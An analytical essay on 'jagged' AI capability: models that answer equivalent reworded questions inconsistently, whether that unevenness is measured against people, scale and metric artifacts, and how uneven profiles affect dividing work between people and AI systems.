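Rewording a theorem doesn't change whether it is true. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) took 50 theorems from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics written in Lean, and tested about six rewordings of each. Some rewordings swapped the sides of an inequality, changing √*x* ≥ 0 to 0 ≤ √*x*, and others replaced a word such as "prime" with its definition. Nine models had to say whether each statement was true.

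All nine models recognized 43 of the theorems in their original wording. At least one rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 2 of these theorems (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 18 (41.9%). A theorem counts as a failure if any of its roughly six rewordings changed the answer, so these percentages are not the share of rewordings that failed. If each of six rewordings independently had a 9% chance of failing, about 43% of theorems would have at least one failure.

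Thomas and Thomas also asked most of the models each question eight times to rule out luck. They called a failure systematic if the model got a reworded theorem right at most a quarter of the time. Haiku had systematic failures on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, or 37.5% with borderline cases included. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 10.6% and 12.8%. Both models are much more like B than A.

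In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) used 350 sets of five logic questions, each with a base question and four variations. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the base questions right, but it got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the sets. If every answer had independently had a 98.9% chance of being right, it would have gotten all five right in about 95% of them. The model got both the base question and its variation right 98.7% of the time when the variation put the question in the passive voice, but only 72.4% of the time when it changed "if P, then Q" to "if not Q, then not P".

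OpenAI's o4-mini completed 96.9% of the sets, so inconsistency isn't inevitable. But more reasoning doesn't always reduce it. With extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose from 50% to 94% on sets with stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on sets about "all" and "some". On 119 of the 250 questions in the latter, it wrongly said the answer could not be determined. These are not the newest models, and the best current ones may well be more consistent.

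Changing the names of variables is an even cleaner test, because it can't affect the mathematics. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One version used meaningless strings such as "qzxwvtnp" as the new names. Average accuracy across 18 models fell only from about 28% to 25%, but the models failed 35.7% of the problems they had solved in the original form.

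Both figures can be right only if the models also solved many renamed problems whose original versions they had failed, about seven for every ten they lost. Each model had only one attempt at each version, so luck probably explains much of the 35.7%. In a later check on 85 of the problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 58.8% to 47.1% when the names were meaningless. *MathAdv* (2026) also found that most of the theorem-proving models it tested solved an original problem and failed its equivalent more often than the reverse, although the numbers were small.

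### Every step but not the whole

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) breaks mathematics problems into intermediate results. Depending on the model, it classifies 33–48% of problems as ones where the model could solve every intermediate result but not the whole problem. Some of these cases were grading errors, and removing them left 24–37%. In others, the outline of the solution was missing a step.

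One case is hard to explain either way. A small model, Qwen3-8B, got both intermediate results of a problem right in all eight attempts. When it was then given the outline and both results, it failed the full problem in all eight attempts. Another model solved the problem from the same information in six of eight attempts. But this was the most extreme of 18 cases that an audit had already labeled as genuine failures, and Qwen3-8B solved 16 of the 18 at least once when it had the intermediate results.

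Luck also matters here, because a system with a 90% chance of getting each of two steps right will fail 19% of two-step tasks even if it combines the results perfectly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined tasks whose steps it could do separately, and o4-mini failed 18%. An error rate of about 10% per step could account for o4-mini's result, but hardly for GPT-4o's.

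Combining steps is also a separate task, since the system has to keep the results and use them in the right order. Someone who can play each note of a sonata individually may still be unable to play the whole piece. Failing to combine steps is therefore weaker evidence of inconsistency than failing a question equivalent to one the system can answer.

### Reliable at one point, unreliable nearby

Users often notice unevenness between tasks that are similar but not identical. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* by placing tasks on a line. The correct answer changes along the line in a random walk, so tasks farther apart tend to have more different answers. An AI system has the correct answers at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between by drawing straight lines between them.

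In a gap of length *L*, the expected squared error at a distance *d* from one end is

*d*(*L* − *d*) / *L*

The error is 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8 between known points, 0.875 one unit from the end, and 0 at the end. In the middle of a gap of length 2, the error is 0.5. Two users with fairly similar questions can therefore get answers with very different errors, and neither can see where the known points are.

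Gans compares the system to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 meters, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 meters, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their time on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Someone who can accept an average of at most 6 meters should refuse to cross, even though the bridge's own average is below that limit. If they could see the spans, they could use only the short ones. A model that accurately indicates when it is likely to be wrong can therefore be useful even when it isn't good enough to trust blindly.

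Doubling the number of supports would shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters and lower the experienced average to 3.4 meters. The cautious user would now cross, but would still spend 80% of the time on the longer span. In this model, larger AI systems make smaller errors but remain just as uneven relative to their average error. Users can learn from experience where a system is reliable, but this is slow when tasks vary in many ways.

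The distances in the model depend on how much correct answers tend to differ, not on what looks similar to people. For real tasks, though, someone has to supply the distances, and Gans suggests they could come from an embedding, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts are close together. A language model's embedding is learned from human writing, so human ideas of similarity would probably affect it.

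The model also doesn't explain different answers to strictly equivalent questions. Such questions must have the same correct answer, so they belong at the same point on the line, which has only one expected error. To separate them, we would have to measure distance by wording, and distance would then no longer represent how much the correct answers differ.

### A small network with known rules

The sources of unevenness are easier to study when we know exactly what a system should have learned. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, attribute unevenness to training that improves some abilities much more than others, but they concede that there is no standard way to list the abilities. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, instead trained small neural networks, with about 40,000 adjustable numbers each, on an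 artificial game whose rules are fully known.

Each round of the game shows a board with four weights distributed among five slots. The lower layer of rules is to add up the weight in each slot. The upper layer uses only the total in slot 1:

| Total in slot 1 | Category | Effect on a hidden switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Low | Turns it off |
| 13–23 | Neutral | Leaves it as it was |
| 24–36 | High | Turns it on |

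When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When it is on, the chances are reversed. The network receives the boards and has to predict the probabilities for the next one, so it must retain information from before any run of neutral boards.

The networks' average error was at most about 0.0003 bits, well below the pass mark of 0.01. But after some specially constructed sequences, their probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points, as much as if they had gotten the switch completely wrong.

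Tsiokos also tested three networks from a later round of training on all 24,435 possible boards and found that they misread the category of 58, 328 and 87 of them. About 92% of these errors were on boards within one unit of a cutoff (slot-1 totals of 11–13 or 23–25), which make up less than 4% of all boards. Training networks on more boards near the cutoffs did not reliably fix the problem.

The experiments point to several causes:

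- **Uneven learning of the lower rules.** A simple statistical readout of the networks' internal activity recovered the total in slot 1 for 97–98% of boards, but the totals in the other slots for only 5–10%. The prediction never required those other totals. In a different game that required all five, the readout could recover them all.
- **Failure to use what the network has learned.** Some networks also learned to report the totals. Feeding their reports into the prediction reduced misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39.
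- **The form of the information.** When networks received the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, they misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. When they received the same totals as ordinary numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10.
- **Forgetting.** After a single training update on the prediction alone, networks that had added perfectly gave the right total in only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases.

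Random variation in the training examples also contributed. Training on the exact probabilities instead nearly eliminated misread boards for two networks but increased them for the third. Tsiokos examined 42 sequences with large errors. Of these, 20 involved a misread board, 3 involved a problem with memory, and the cause of the other 19 is unknown.

The comparison of input formats bears most directly on whether a system can be uneven by its own standard. The two formats have the same information, rules, and correct answers, yet the results differ greatly. Identifying this difference doesn't require knowing what people find easy.

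The errors near the cutoffs are more ambiguous. A total of 12 is no harder than a total of 5 for a program that adds exactly, but it is much harder for any method that adds approximately, because a small mistake changes the category. If we define difficulty as closeness to a cutoff, the networks fail mostly on the hardest boards and look quite even. The study covers one small game with three networks per condition, and its results may not carry over to large language models.

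### Who decides what is equivalent?

One objection is that this kind of unevenness would also depend on a human baseline, because people choose which tasks count as near or equivalent. In The Yale Review, for example, Mitchell calls certain rewordings "(to a human) equivalent."

For formal tasks, we can prove that two wordings are equivalent, and proof is a better guide than human judgment. Logic guarantees that "if P, then Q" and "if not Q, then not P" are equivalent, and algebra guarantees that renaming *r* changes nothing. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 of their rewordings that an AI model had written by varying connecting phrases, and found that 7 were wrong. Some had turned a one-way statement into "if and only if", so models that rejected them were right. They also found 4 faulty rewordings among 129 groups of questions in an existing benchmark, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second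 place to fourth among four models.

But a proof that two problems are equivalent doesn't by itself show that they are the same task. Any two proved statements are equivalent in the sense that each is true if the other is. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (2026) gives the example of *n* × 1 = *n* and the statement that a string of characters equals itself. By this test, Fermat's Last Theorem, which was posed in the 17th century and proved only in the 1990s, is equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Hardly anyone would call a system inconsistent for proving only one of them.

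A stricter test could count two problems as the same task only if a short program can turn one into the other without solving either. Problems that differ only in their variable names would pass, but Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 would not. Someone would still have to decide how short the program must be, although that decision needn't involve people's abilities.

Equivalent problems can also require different amounts of work. Most people can multiply 17 by 24 on paper but would struggle to multiply XVII by XXIV using only Roman numerals. The numbers are the same, so people are also uneven by their own standard. This unevenness is real, but it isn't necessarily a lapse.

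In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested models on competition problems in scrambled text, with instructions for unscrambling it. A program can reverse every change exactly, so no information is lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one set of problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran down and up the columns. Both changes are simple for a program to undo, but a model that reads text in rows may have much more work to do for the columns. Golikov and colleagues chose changes that a person could undo with pen and paper, which makes failures look surprising to people but doesn't show that the changes are equally small for a model.

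The mix of rewordings in a benchmark also affects which system looks more consistent. Thomas and Thomas found that Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the rewordings that swapped the sides of a comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. When rewordings replaced terms with their definitions, GPT-4o failed 10% and Sonnet 6–8%. A single reliable contradiction is enough to show that a system is inconsistent, but how inconsistent it is overall depends on how we weight the pairs.

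The objection still mostly holds outside formal tasks. No proof can establish that two requests for a tactful email are the same request, so people have to judge whether they are, and they may disagree.

### Do human skills predict one another better?

Mitchell also claims in The Yale Review that for humans, "one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills", but not for AI. Mitchell cites no study for the comparison, though the idea resembles Karpathy's remark that human abilities are highly correlated.

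Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so Mitchell's claim is wrong if it is about differences between AI systems. But Mitchell probably means something closer to everyday experience, where we can safely assume that a person who can prove a graduate-level theorem can also count how often two lines cross.

That assumption works because we know a lot about people and the order in which they learn things. Suppose every AI model that could prove the theorem miscounted the crossings. Success at the proof would then perfectly predict failure at the count, and only our expectations, which we learned from people, would be wrong. Part of what Mitchell describes may therefore be strangeness in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, which users could learn to predict.

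The claim is more convincing for nearly identical questions, but it doesn't hold for all models. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4-mini's answer to a question is a poor predictor of whether it will correctly answer the "if not Q, then not P" version. For o4-mini, it is an excellent predictor because the model answers both versions correctly 98.6% of the time.

To compare AI with people, researchers would have to give both the same pairs of questions, repeat some questions to see how often answers change by chance, and compare the inconsistency beyond that. Gu and Chen write that negation causes substantially more trouble for language models than for people, but they did not give people their questions. Thomas and Thomas didn't measure human consistency either. Their results are good evidence that Claude Haiku 4.5 is inconsistent about theorems it knows, but not that it is more inconsistent than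 a mathematics student.

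## If jaggedness is relative to people, is it therefore unreal?

Logic alone can expose some inconsistencies in an AI system, but the most common kind of jaggedness is a mismatch with what people find easy and hard. Being relative to people doesn't make this jaggedness just an impression they have of AI, because many properties exist only in relation to something and still have causes and effects.

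Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*, use poison as an example. A thing is poisonous only relative to some kind of creature, such as humans or rats. They see no great mystery in this, since a plant is poisonous to a creature if, roughly, eating it makes that creature sick.

Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, which are toxic or even fatal to most other mammals, according to *Animal Age Affects the Gut Microbiota and Immune System in Captive Koalas*. Whether the leaves poison an animal depends on both the leaves and the animal. *Gene and genome-centric analyses of koala and wombat fecal microbiomes* describes toxic compounds that the trees produce as a defense against animals that eat them. Koalas have extra genes from a family that may help them detoxify the leaves. If koalas lost this ability, the same leaves would poison them.

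Jaggedness relative to people can change in the same way. If people forgot how to count line crossings, a model that is bad at counting them would become less jagged, even though its answers would be the same. So a jaggedness score can depend on which people the model is compared with and still describe something real.

Byrne and Hilbert reject a similar account of color, on which a thing is only ever green to someone. "Green to someone" can't just mean "looks green to them", because that explanation uses the word it is supposed to explain. "Jagged to people" would have the same problem if it meant "seems jagged to people". The definition given earlier avoids this by comparing the share of people who succeed at each task with the system's success rate. A system could therefore be jagged even if nobody noticed, and people who had seen only its strangest mistakes could think it more jagged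 than it is.

### When a pattern is an artifact

An artifact is a pattern that comes from the way someone measures a thing rather than from the thing itself. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, discussed the long tradition of studying the same thing in several ways to check that it is real. Eronen, in *Robustness and Reality*, describes the procedure as using independent methods, looking for results that stay the same across them, finding where the results stop doing so, and explaining why. If three independent methods each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.8%. Eronen treats agreement between methods as a reason, of varying strength, to believe that something is real.

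To apply this test to jaggedness, we have to keep the baseline the same. Mathematics students and ordinary adults are different baselines, just as humans and rats are, so a system can be jagged relative to one group and not the other without either result being an artifact. But a pattern would be an artifact if it vanished when researchers took another random sample of adults, switched to an equally good scale, or drew a new list of tasks from the same kind of work.

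The earlier indication that Gemini had become smoother does badly on this test, because it relied on a mixed baseline and reversed when the puzzle baseline used assumed expert scores.

The choice of scale can also create unevenness. Suppose people solve 40 problems of one type or 60 of another in an hour, and an AI system solves 80 or 120. The system's lead looks uneven, at 40 problems on one type and 60 on the other, but it is twice as fast at both. *To transform or not to transform* gives a psychology example in which a hint speeds up younger adults by 100 milliseconds and older adults by 130. The hint saves both groups about 14% of their time, so the difference vanishes on a logarithmic scale. But ordinary time is the natural scale for researchers who study how long mental processes take. A pattern that vanishes on another scale is an artifact only if that scale suits the purpose equally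 well.

Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, found both outcomes in genetics. In data on about 300,000 people, genes seemed to affect height differently in men and women when height was measured in centimeters, but not on a logarithmic scale. A genetic variant that makes everyone 1% taller adds more centimeters to men, because they are taller on average. For testosterone, the difference between the sexes largely remained on every scale the researchers tried.

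However, *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling can't remove a pattern in which one group scores higher in some conditions and lower in others, as long as scores stay in order. Reversals in the order of difficulty also remain if every task is rescaled in the same way. AI systems still do better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so this part of their jaggedness doesn't depend on the scale. If they overtook people at everything, much of the remaining jaggedness would be differences in the size of their lead, which do depend on the scale.

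Scoring rules need a similar check. A system that gets each digit right 95% of the time will score only about 60% on ten-digit answers if one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Whether this drop is an artifact depends on whether a nearly correct number is useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts a related dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in AI models. The choice of metric explains some of these jumps, but others also appear on measures that give partial credit.

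### What the mismatch does to a job

Jaggedness relative to people is a comparison, like being taller than someone. An AI system can be jagged relative to people without doing anything to them, whereas a poison acts on the creature that eats it. Many comparisons have no consequences, but this one does when people and AI systems share a job.

In *On Jaggedness* (2026), Dominic Coey shows this with a simple model. A job has several steps, and its output is the product of the success rates on all of them. If it is cheap enough to separate the steps, the better worker can do each one. Here are a person and three AI systems with invented success rates:

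| Worker | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Output alone | Output if the better of this worker and the person does each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.405 | – |
| Jagged AI | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.376 | 0.846 |
| Even AI | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.376 | 0.585 |
| Human-like AI | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.405 |

The three AI systems do about equally well alone, and slightly worse than the person. But the jagged one more than doubles what the person can achieve, while the human-like one adds nothing because the person is better at every step. The even system has the same success rate at every step, and it also helps because it is better than the person at step 3. The benefit depends on how the system's profile differs from the person's.

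A bad division of work can lower output as much as a good one raises it. If a manager gives the jagged system only step 2, output falls to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18, less than half of what either worker achieves alone. With the human-like system, even the worst division gives 0.376.

Coey points out that some jobs are too messy to split into separate steps. If one worker has to do both step 2 and step 3, a person does better on the pair than the AI system (0.45 against 0.38), and the best possible output drops from 0.846 to about 0.45. If steps 1 and 2 have to stay together instead, it drops only to 0.77. The loss is larger when the inseparable steps combine one of the AI system's strengths with one of its weaknesses.

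Passing work back and forth may also reduce output. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents a model in which the benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can do the neighboring steps too. Suppose that each handover between the person and the jagged system has a 10% chance of ruining the job. Using the better worker at every step takes two handovers and gives an output of 0.686. Having the person do steps 1 and 2 takes only one handover and gives an output of 0.693. The person should then do step 1 even though the AI system is better at it.

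### How people judge AI by human patterns

To divide work well with an AI system, people have to predict where it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 examples of how people make these predictions, using questions from 79 tasks. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate.

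Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict these revisions and used it to estimate how well eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 was the best match, scoring 0.569 out of 1, for users who rely on a model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right. It was the worst, at 0.379, for users who require a 99% chance. The ranking is not very informative, though, because the models are now old and the best match at 99% scored only 0.392.

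A hypothetical example in the study shows how a more capable model can do worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people usually learn before multivariable. A user who sees the second model solve the advanced problems may trust it with all three subjects. If the user asks it the same number of questions about each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The first model, used only for arithmetic, makes no mistakes, even though the second can answer every question the first can.

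Vafa and colleagues measured what people expect of AI, which may differ from what people find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, connect the two. On 414 mathematics problems, ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how many people failed each one. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems people found harder, although this effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's success.

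In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants repeatedly choose whether a person or an AI system should solve a problem. People solved 78% of an easy set and 23% of a hard set, while the AI system solved 66% of each. The best choice was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which gives an average of 72%. After 60 rounds with feedback, 55% of participants chose this division when the AI system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 73% did when it was presented as a "black box". There were only 117 participants, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but many people still failed to find the best division. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they had seen evidence against it.

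An experiment by researchers at Microsoft, Stanford and the University of Chicago had a different result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

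More mistakes led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one mistake, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But which diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. Participants bid $0.23 on average after seeing mistakes on simple diagrams and $0.25 after seeing them on complex ones, a gap that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.16).

This doesn't prove that people are indifferent to jaggedness. Opposite changes could cancel out in an average bid, since someone who learns that the tool fails on simple diagrams might sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones. Mistakes on simple diagrams did lower participants' expectations of AI more than mistakes on complex ones (*p* = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five mistakes on simple diagrams also bid less than those who saw five on complex ones.

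Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern if they can see it clearly. In their experiment, the mistakes were all at one end of the range, so the pattern was easy to spot. Users rely on calculators, which are very unlike people, because they know what calculators can do. If this explanation is right, a mismatch with human difficulty matters most for trust when users know little else about what a system can do.

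### Which purposes need a human baseline?

Dividing work between people and AI requires a human baseline, because the best use of an AI system depends on what the people working with it can do. The right baseline is the people who would do the job, not average adults. If the company in Coey's model hired someone with a 97% success rate at step 3, it would no longer need the jagged system for that step. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure what people and AI achieve together. Such benchmarks could distinguish the three AI systems in the table, which look almost identical when tested without people.

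Deciding how much to trust an AI system also depends on a human baseline, but that baseline is what users expect of the system, which may differ from how well they would do the task themselves. Their expectations can become more accurate with experience, though *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that experience can't fully correct people's misjudgments of AI.

Explaining a system's failures doesn't require a human baseline. Methylxanthines are the compounds that make chocolate toxic, and by the figures in *Some food toxic for pets*, dry cocoa powder contains about 12 times as much of them as milk chocolate does. A chemist can measure this without knowing who will eat the chocolate, but a vet judging whether it is dangerous has to know the species, because people can safely eat amounts that would poison animals that break the compounds down more slowly. Likewise,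 researchers didn't need human scores to find that the form of the input caused some of the small networks' errors.

Comparing two AI systems doesn't require people either. Researchers can give both systems the same tasks and see which does better, though they still have to choose a scale. Suppose one system's error rate falls from 10% to 5% while another's falls from 4% to 1%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4, but the weaker system now makes five times as many errors as the stronger one, up from two and a half times. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that similar metrics could disagree in this way about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI is growing, and argues that the right metric depends on how useful each improvement is. To find out which of two systems would be more useful to its staff, a company has to compare both with the staff as well as with each other.
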